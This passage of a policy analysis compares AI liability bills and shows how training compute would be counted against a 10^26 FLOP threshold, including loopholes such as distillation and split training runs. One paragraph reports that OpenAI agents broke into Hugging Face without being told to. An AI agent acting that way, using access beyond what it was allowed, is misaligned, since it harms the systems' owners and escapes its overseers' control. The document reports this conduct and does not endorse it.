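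Exclusive liability gives victims an obvious defendant and saves companies the expense of each insuring against the same accident. The ARCH Act also concentrates liability on developers, but it exempts other companies only from claims under the Act, so a hospital's careless software supplier could still be liable for negligence. Under Trout's proposal, only the developer would be liable for a critical occurrence, and once losses passed the cap, the remaining victims would depend on the government or go unpaid.

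The nuclear comparison also suggests a different defendant in some cases. Nuclear law holds the reactor's operator liable and largely protects the company that built it. A developer that hosts its own model is both builder and operator. But when a developer posts weights and a stranger runs a copy, the nuclear rule would seem to make the stranger liable. Trout's choice of the developer is still more practical, because strangers running downloaded models rarely have insurance or much money. But it departs from his precedent and bases liability on training or release rather than operation.

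### Duties and shields in California and Illinois

California's vetoed SB 1047 was not a strict liability bill, but it gave training a larger role than most of the liability bills do. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Rhode Island's 2025 bill used the same definition. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely before starting initial training.

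The developer also had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue, but the bill did not give victims a new right to sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

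SB 1047 would have regulated training closely without making developers liable for every accident. A developer would have broken the law by missing a required precaution before a training run, even if no harm followed. Under the ARCH Act, a developer faces no liability for careless training until severe harm occurs.

According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), SB 3444, a bill considered in Illinois, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. These harms include the death or serious injury of 100 people, at least $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

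These figures are close to those in the ARCH Act, but they have the opposite effect. If a developer carelessly skipped an important test and a user then got its model to help make a weapon that killed 150 people, the ARCH Act would relieve the victims' families of having to prove negligence. Under SB 3444, proving negligence would not be enough, so the families would be worse off than the family of a single victim of an ordinary accident. Publishing reports is useful, but it is a small requirement in exchange for that protection. SB 315, the frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in July, was a separate bill.

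### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are liable for what they build, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But Weil warned in the same article that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

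Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, have to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, said he would not look to the current statute for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thought that companies could no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. Bailey's view is probably the safer reading of the law, because knowing that agents sometimes hack is not the same as knowing about a particular break-in.

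Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend that statute with their AI Agent Accountability Act. Shortly before the bill was announced, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan as making companies liable for "reckless design" and users for reckless deployment. The bill as announced seems to set a lower bar for holding developers liable. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it is easier to prove than recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known serious risk.

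The bill would add both criminal and civil liability, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The criminal penalties give its sponsors a good reason to require some fault. A developer's training choices could supply much of the evidence of fault, although training itself would not trigger liability. A developer that had trained a model on hacking exercises could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect the model to be able to hack. It might also have to explain why it had not trained the model to refuse.

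Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress at a Senate hearing to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in early October, would do so. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents. On these accounts, liability follows from what an agent does, and the training run matters only because it helps make a company the agent's developer. The draft is therefore closer to Rhode Island's approach than to the ARCH Act's declaration.

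Congress could also block state rules about training. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft in June 2026 that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A state statute that declares "development, training, and release" abnormally dangerous would clearly be at risk. A statute that made companies pay for an agent's wrongful acts, without naming training, would be more likely to survive, though much would depend on how Congress worded the final law and whether it protected ordinary tort claims. This gives state legislators a practical reason to leave out the word "training" if they gain little from it.

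| Proposal | Standard of liability | What training or compute does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Strict | Training is part of the declared activity; 10^26 FLOP helps define the developer | Catastrophic harm only; no cap on damages |
| Rhode Island, 2025 | Strict for the developer, if the model's conduct would be wrongful in a human | 10^26 operations and $100 million define the model; initial training identifies the developer | Non-users only; no liability if the user intended or could have anticipated the conduct |
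| Rhode Island, 2026 | As in 2025 | Initial training or fine-tuning identifies the developer; no threshold | Defences also bar claims under other law |
| Aguirre | Strict above the safe harbours | Low compute is a route back to fault-based liability | Highly capable, general and autonomous systems |
| Trout | Strict and exclusive | Developing a frontier model identifies who pays | Critical occurrences; capped, with compulsory insurance |
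| SB 1047 | Reasonable care, with specific duties | Duties begin before training; compute defines the model and limits some fines | Critical harm; enforcement by the state |
| SB 3444 | Shield unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | No role in the standard | Critical harms; developer must publish reports |
| CLAIM Act | Strict | Not the trigger | Harm to third parties |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Lack of reasonable safeguards, with actual or expected knowledge | Not the trigger, but useful evidence | Hacking |

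## Setting the threshold and counting the compute

A statute that covers models trained with "more than 10^26 FLOP" leaves open how to estimate the total and which computation counts as training. Two competent engineers could therefore examine the same training run and reach totals on opposite sides of the threshold. Their disagreement matters more under a strict liability statute than under a reporting law such as California's SB 53, because it could determine whether an injured person has to prove negligence, rather than what paperwork a company has to file.

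### Estimating a run

The usual estimate for a language model is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the factor of six. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four, so training takes roughly 6N operations per token.

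Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^26. If the developer uses 42 trillion tokens instead, the total is about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP and the run crosses the threshold.

An outsider could easily put the wrong numbers into this formula. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. If the model in the example had two trillion parameters but used 400 billion per token, someone who knew only the larger number would get 4.8 × 10^26, five times the correct figure. D counts a token every time the model trains on it, so someone who knew only the size of the dataset would get too low a total if the model had trained on it several times.

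The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run at 40% of that speed for 96 days, they perform about 9.95 × 10^25 operations, and one more day takes the run past 10^26. The achieved share is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. Peak speed also roughly doubles when a chip uses eight-bit numbers instead of sixteen-bit ones. A plaintiff who knows only how many chips ran and for how long could therefore get an estimate that is several times too high or too low.

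Even with good information, the two methods give different estimates. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. They suggest requiring both estimates and taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the formula gave 9.6 × 10^25 and the hardware records gave 1.4 times as much, the mean would be about 1.14 × 10^26, and the model would be covered.

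The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a company choose how to estimate its training compute, provided it expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. This tolerance is sensible for deciding who should notify a regulator, but it would work badly in a lawsuit, because the actual compute behind a reported 8 × 10^25 could be as high as 1.04 × 10^26. A liability statute should specify which estimate courts must use.

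The choice of unit is easier. SB 53 refers to "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A liability statute could copy both rules.

### Adding a cost test

Rhode Island's 2025 bill, like California's vetoed SB 1047, would have covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the hardware example. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours, so it costs more than $100 million only if a chip-hour costs more than about $1.44. The run would meet the test at $2 an hour, when it would cost $139 million, but not at $1, when it would cost $69 million.

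Published estimates do not settle whether such a run would fall above or below the line. Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, which implies $70 million for 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million.

The cost test also favours efficient developers. A company whose chips ran at 60% of their peak speed would need only 46 million chip-hours for the same run, and would stay under $100 million unless a chip-hour cost more than $2.16. The test also gets weaker over time. If computation becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year, a rate that Erben and colleagues cite, $100 million will buy nearly two and a half times as much after three years.

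SB 1047 calculated the cost of training from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to a committee of the California State Assembly. In a liability case, that wording would let the defendant choose a convenient price, and the plaintiff would have to prove that the choice was unreasonable, which is harder than proving that it was wrong. A legislature that wants a cost test should name a published price index or set the hourly price itself.

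*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that either high cost or high compute should be enough to trigger a law. A developer can buy training data written by people, which is expensive but uses no compute, or generate data by machine, which is cheap but uses a lot. If a law required both high cost and high compute, the developer could avoid it by keeping just one of them low, rather than both.

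This is a good answer to gaming, but a separate cost trigger would lead to arguments over which staff, data and experiments to count. A compute threshold alone is probably better for liability. The $100 million test is mainly meant to spare small companies, and few of them could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP anyway.

### Which computation counts

Casper and colleagues propose counting all the resources a developer uses for a project, except those that are openly available or go to work that only reduces risks to society. They would allow reasonable estimates but require itemised reports that an auditor could check, and they want regulators to update the rules regularly.

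The European Commission's general rule is narrower and counts the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. SB 53's definition, as Orrick describes it, is less detailed.

| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society | Counts |
| Failed or exploratory runs | Do not count | Count | Not mentioned |
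| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Does not count | Counts, unless that model was openly available | Not mentioned |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Do not count | Do not count | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer trains five candidate models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best. Casper and colleagues would count all five, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission would probably count only the released model, because the other four contributed nothing to it beyond what the staff learned from training them.

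The narrower rule, which excludes discarded runs, is better for liability. Those runs left nothing in the weights that caused the injury. A large laboratory's experiments also often inform several models, so if they counted, the parties would argue about which experiments belonged to which model. If a model injures somebody during a run that the developer later abandons, a court can measure that run by itself.

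**Generated data.** The developer of the earlier run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP might follow it with reinforcement learning. If the model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and the developer trains it on the most useful trillion, that training adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 9.84 × 10^25, just under the threshold. But generating each token takes about 2N operations, so generating all 10 trillion takes another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If generation counts, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

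SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a developer could argue that this covers only the weight updates. Erben and colleagues propose a sensible test, which counts the compute used to generate training material if the generation depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it, so a count that left out the games would miss nearly all the compute.

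It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to generate data that any developer could reuse. Erben and colleagues would exclude it, while the European Commission includes it unless the data is publicly accessible. Under the Commission's rule, a developer could reduce its count by posting its generated data online. Excluding the compute for all reusable data would be simpler, and it would fit a rule about training, because producing such data does not set the model's parameters.

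In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending less than $6 million directly on developing its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that helped train V3.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could use distillation to avoid a threshold. It could train a teacher model with, say, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, never release it, and sell a student model trained with 2 × 10^25. They estimate that distillation and similar forms of reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about a factor of ten. They suggest that a law could either cover any student whose teacher crossed the threshold or apply a threshold ten times lower to all models made this way.

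The teacher rule is much better suited to a lawsuit than the tenfold figure. Whether a teacher crossed 10^26 is a question about past events. The tenfold figure is a rough maximum from a handful of mostly small models, and defendants would attack it in every case. But the teacher rule needs a limit for companies that distil another firm's model through its public interface, because they may not know how much compute went into the teacher, and the victim may not either.

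*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning then usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeated it so often that measuring it each time seemed impractical. The figures soon changed, and Erben and colleagues put training after pretraining at about 20% of the total for DeepSeek's R1.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, the point at which they expect a model to become measurably better at predicting text. This would exempt tens of thousands of lightly modified models from the law. But in the example above, reinforcement learning adds only about 11%, even including all the generated attempts, so none of it would count. Predicting text is also a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds, since its largest gains have come in mathematics and programming.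 A developer should have to count all of its own later training.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and suggest a threshold of between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 for such models if the ordinary threshold is 10^26. The European Commission instead adds the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to enlarge it. If a developer spent 5 × 10^25 on the original model and 6 × 10^25 on the enlarged one, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. This method does not correct for the savings, but it avoids litigation over how large they were.

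The same choice arises when developers combine models. If a company merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission's rule counts the total, 10^26 FLOP. If the ten become parts of a single mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

Three companies could split the training of one model, each using 4 × 10^25 FLOP and passing the weights to the next. No single company's run would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the finished model would if the law counted all 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to produce its weights. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They would also count the compute behind anything the developer had openly released in the six months before a project began, so that it could not release a half-trained model and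 restart the count from zero.

The total compute determines whether a model is covered, but not who should pay. If a startup uses 10^24 FLOP to adapt an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the original developer did the training that made the model large. The EU treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

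If a US liability statute borrowed that rule unchanged, it could leave a gap. One company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another add 2 × 10^25. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but the first company would be below the threshold and the second would have added less than a third of the first company's compute. A legislature could close the gap by holding both companies liable when they worked under an agreement. If they had no agreement, it could accept that neither is strictly liable, since neither did enough training on its own to meet the statute's threshold.

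Pistillo and Villalobos also want to count unusually heavy computation during use, when a model works longer on each request. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can substitute for about 100 times as much training. Under their proposal, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could cross a threshold of 10^26. This makes some sense for a regulator interested in what a system can do. But it is a poor basis for liability for training, because a customer or hosting company may decide how long the model works, and could put the developer over the threshold years after training ended.

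### The date of the count

A regulator can update a company's compute count as training continues, but a court has to apply the threshold to an injury on a particular date. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A developer releases a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP in January, the model injures somebody in March, and further training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 in June. The European Commission treats these versions as one model. For liability, the count should include only the compute used up to the version that caused the injury. Otherwise, a developer could become strictly liable for an old accident by training the model further.

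If an injury occurs early in a training run, the statute should count the run's planned total compute. Counting only the compute used so far would exclude much of the harm during training that a training rule is best suited to cover. For example, if an agent damaged a water system a fifth of the way through a run planned for 3 × 10^26, the count would be only 6 × 10^25. Developers already have the planned total. The European Commission asks them to estimate their compute before pretraining begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold.

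The threshold may also change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's figure from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to exceed the existing threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to an update. A state that revises its liability threshold should apply the number in force when the main training run began, so that developers and their insurers know the rule in advance.

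### Proving the count after an injury

The European Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability laws, which operate in a very different setting. A regulator can ask for a developer's figures during training, but an injured person usually starts after the harm, perhaps years after the run, and has to use the defendant's records to prove that the run crossed the threshold. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that SB 53 gives a right to sue to whistleblowers but not to people injured by a model, so it offers little help.

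Before suing, the victim's lawyers could look for public statements about the size of the developer's data centres and the length of the training run. If the developer has posted the weights, an expert can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens may still be secret. High test scores may suggest a large run, but they are weaker evidence because a distilled model can score well after a small one.

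Once a US lawsuit is under way, the plaintiff can demand documents from the developer through a process called discovery. Developers would probably resist handing over a model's design and details of its training data, which are trade secrets. Erben and colleagues consider hardware records less sensitive. The plaintiff could also subpoena the cloud company's billing records, which show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. But those records give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, since the developer may have used some of the chips for other work. They are also less useful if the developer owns its data centres or spread the run across several providers.

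The plaintiff generally has to show that the run more likely than not crossed the threshold. When the total is 5 × 10^26, this should be easy even with rough records. Near the 10^26 threshold, each side would hire an expert, and the case might depend on whether the chips averaged 38% or 42% of their peak speed. Strict liability is supposed to spare victims a costly technical dispute over whether the developer was careful, but a badly written threshold would draw them into another over how much compute the run used.

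### Records and presumptions

US law generally requires a company to preserve evidence only once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a developer could lawfully delete its training logs long before anyone was hurt. A liability statute should require developers to keep the important logs while the model is in use and until the deadline for claims has passed.

Erben and colleagues list what a regulator would need, and a court would need much the same: the type and number of chips used in each phase, how long they ran, how much of their peak speed they achieved, the model's design, and the method used to estimate the compute. Averages for each phase would normally be enough, so the developer would not have to keep a log for every chip. Such logs would be enormous, because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. A company that sells or shares unfinished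 weights should also have to pass on a signed statement of the compute used to produce them, because the next developer needs that figure to calculate its own total.

The duty to keep records would need a penalty. The simplest is a presumption that the run crossed the threshold if the developer cannot produce its records, which the developer could still rebut with other evidence. Without a presumption, a developer whose true total was 1.1 × 10^26 operations might be better off losing the logs.

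A legislature could go further and shift the burden of proof even when the records exist. SB 53 does this in whistleblower cases, where the burden moves to the developer once the whistleblower makes an initial showing. In a compute case, the initial showing might be that the defendant had access to enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, or had already told a regulator that it was a frontier developer. Aguirre's safe harbour would put the burden on the developer from the start, which is simpler but would let plaintiffs demand sensitive records from companies that clearly never came near the threshold.

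With an initial showing, most small companies could end the dispute quickly. At the speed assumed earlier, a firm that never had more than 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and its cloud bills would prove how few chips it had. The burden would fall mainly on large developers close to the threshold, which are also best able to keep good records.

The same records could help people injured by models below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could use training compute as evidence of whether harm was foreseeable, even where no statute sets a threshold. Someone injured by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would still have to prove negligence, but could argue from the size of the training run that the developer should have expected a powerful model and tested it accordingly.

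## How well a compute threshold tracks danger

Even perfect records would show a court only how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous it is. Training compute is a reasonable way to find models that deserve a closer look, but it has become a worse guide to danger since the first thresholds appeared in 2023. A threshold can cover harmless models or leave out dangerous ones, and the second error is more serious for a liability rule.

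### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that compute tracks capability, that it is fairly easy to estimate and check, and that developers cannot cut it much without making the model worse. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers.

Scaling laws link compute to capability. As developers add compute, data and parameters together, a model's loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) falls smoothly. Particular abilities are less predictable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which got almost every sum wrong until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved quickly. These jumps make compute a poor predictor of any one ability, but they are also a reason to watch the largest runs, because nobody yet knows what abilities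 will appear in them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly argues for using compute over tests of dangerous abilities, because a test cannot reveal a kind of failure that its designers never thought of.

Heim and Koessler made only modest claims about how well compute indicates risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is rough. If, for illustration, each of these three correlations were 0.8 and the four quantities were not otherwise connected, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

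They therefore recommend compute only as a first filter, and add that tort law should "of course not hinge on compute thresholds". They give no separate argument for this, but it fits their general principle that a cruder measure should have lighter and more provisional consequences.

### The case against

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, argued that better data, further training and new designs can all improve a model without much more compute. It cited, among other examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. It also argued that risk depends on safeguards and on where people use the model. The paper drew on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab.

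This kind of comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because parameter count alone does not determine training compute. A small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on a great deal of text. The Llama model was also newer, so the example mainly shows that methods improve over time, which Heim and Koessler accepted.

Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025 and had broadly similar abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3 and that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10^25 to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude figure is rough, but even the top of Epoch's range, 10^26, is less than a quarter of the Grok figure. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok-3 but probably not Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

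### How many models cross the line

In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. About a year later, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch called its Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative and thought the true total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below 10^26.

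When developers disclosed too little about a model, Epoch often estimated its compute from its test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are useful for counting models but too imprecise for a lawsuit over a model near the threshold. They also can't show how well compute tracks capability, because the method assumes that the two are related.

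Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covered only one or two record-breaking runs in 2025 would then cover a large part of the industry by 2030.

### The same ability for less compute

More models are crossing the threshold, while the abilities that motivated it are becoming achievable below it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long it takes for the training compute needed for a given level of ability to halve: eight months according to Epoch AI, about seven and a half months according to an academic study, and six months according to a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in 20 to 27 months.

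The largest training runs may still produce the most capable models, so a fixed threshold would continue to cover the frontier. But a model that can help somebody attack a power grid remains just as dangerous after a stronger one appears, unless the grid's defences improve. Those defences may not improve as fast as models do.

Better data explains part of the trend. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, so the compute needed for the same performance halved roughly every 13 months. This is slower than the other estimates, but the runs used a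 ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the exact rate may not carry over. The result supports Cohere's claim that data can matter as much as the number of operations.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another sign of how quickly abilities spread. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking they trail by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

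Some open-weight models are large enough that they may cross the threshold. But Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Under the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on more than 550 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly 14 times the 40 trillion in the earlier worked example. Models of this size will therefore almost always fall below the threshold, however capable they become.

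### Training after pretraining

Heim and Koessler expected pretraining compute to remain critical, and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth. This view could soon be tested against OpenAI's models. The scores below come from a composite ability index that Anthropic used, as reported by Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

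| Model | Epoch AI's estimate of training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | No figure | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | No figure | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

GPT-4.5 used about 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of its progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before answering. Epoch AI (2026), in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, also attributed faster progress on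 three of its four measures to reasoning models.

Counting reinforcement learning in the total, as California's SB 53 does, only partly fixes the problem. The similar losses suggest that o3 started from something like GPT-4o. If later training made up 20% of o3's compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, the total would have been about 4.75 × 10^25. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would then have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI may have used much more compute on o3, in which case ranking the two models by compute would match ranking them by capability, but outsiders cannot tell.

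Pretraining has since become important again. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures to calculate that OpenAI's measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since February, by about 0.156 a year.

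What the recent acceleration means for a compute threshold depends on its cause. If OpenAI began to use far more compute, the totals will have risen with the models' abilities and a threshold will have caught the change. If it found more efficient methods, the totals may have risen much less. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks efficiency gains account for a large part of the acceleration, and so prefers loss to compute as a measure. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied its accumulated research and spare compute all at once. Both causes probably played a part, and the loss figures alone cannot separate them.

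### Training data and compute at use

Two developers can use the same amount of compute, yet one's model can be more dangerous because they chose different training data. Suppose one developer removes material about cyberattacks before training, and its model scores 80% on a hacking test while the other's scores 90%. The filtered model fails twice as much of the test, but training the two models would take nearly the same number of operations. A model that scores 80% could still be dangerous, so removing material does not necessarily make a very capable model harmless.

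A model's danger also varies after training ends, because users can let it work for longer. Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks and rated each task by how long it would take a person. According to The Decoder, the same weights could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and about 10.5 hours with ten million.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing compute-threshold regime bases duties on training compute, and none on the compute used to run a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that leaving out inference compute may lead policymakers to underestimate a model's impact. A training threshold can at best track a model's danger under ordinary use, not under the heavy use that a well-funded attacker could afford.

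### Biological models

A threshold of 10^26 would miss specialised biological models. These include protein-structure predictors and language models trained on genetic and protein sequences. Some could, in principle, help a skilled person design a more dangerous pathogen. Heim and Koessler report that these models generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 in 2025 and found none.

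President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times below its general one. Heim and Koessler doubted whether such a threshold made sense. Researchers have studied scaling laws much less in biology, and data quality matters more there. The rule might also cover a large part of the field, because so many groups can afford the compute.

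Doubts about using a compute threshold for biological models are stronger for liability than for reporting. A university laboratory can easily file a report about a protein model, but it might be unable to buy insurance against a pandemic. A biological model also seldom causes harm by itself. If a terrorist used a general-purpose agent to operate a small design tool, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations could make the agent's developer strictly liable and leave the toolmaker liable only for negligence, even if the tool supplied the critical step. For these models, legislators would do better to name the dangerous ability in the statute than to guess at a number of operations.

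### What the errors cost a liability rule

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute the smallest role among three kinds of threshold. It recommends using compute to identify models for scrutiny, capability tests as the main trigger for safety measures, and risk estimates to help set the capability threshold. US aviation guidance sets a risk threshold of one in a billion flight-hours for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, but nobody can estimate the risks of AI with anything like that confidence.

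That advice is about decisions made before any harm occurs, such as whether to release a model. Under a liability rule, the developer pays for harm that has already happened, so the legislature does not have to predict how much there will be. The threshold decides only which victims can recover damages without proving negligence.

Including harmless models does less damage under strict liability than under licensing. If a law required a licence to train above 10^26, the developer of a harmless model would still have to pay for tests and wait for approval. Under strict liability, the developer would owe no damages if the model never hurt anyone. Even a capable model may not cause measurable harm. Polls listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, despite the release of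 models that are very good at hacking, though the polls could easily have missed attacks on companies or a rare disaster.

Including too many models still has drawbacks. If the statute requires insurance, developers of harmless models have to buy it, and insurers that cannot tell which models are harmless will charge all developers more to cover the uncertainty. A large model can also cause accidents that have nothing to do with its size, such as when a customer falls after following its bad advice about a ladder. It would be arbitrary to hold the developer strictly liable because the training run used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while a rival whose model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and gave the same advice was liable only for negligence. The ARCH Act largely avoids this problem by covering only catastrophic harm. A less drastic limit would cover only harms connected with the dangerous abilities that justified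 the rule.

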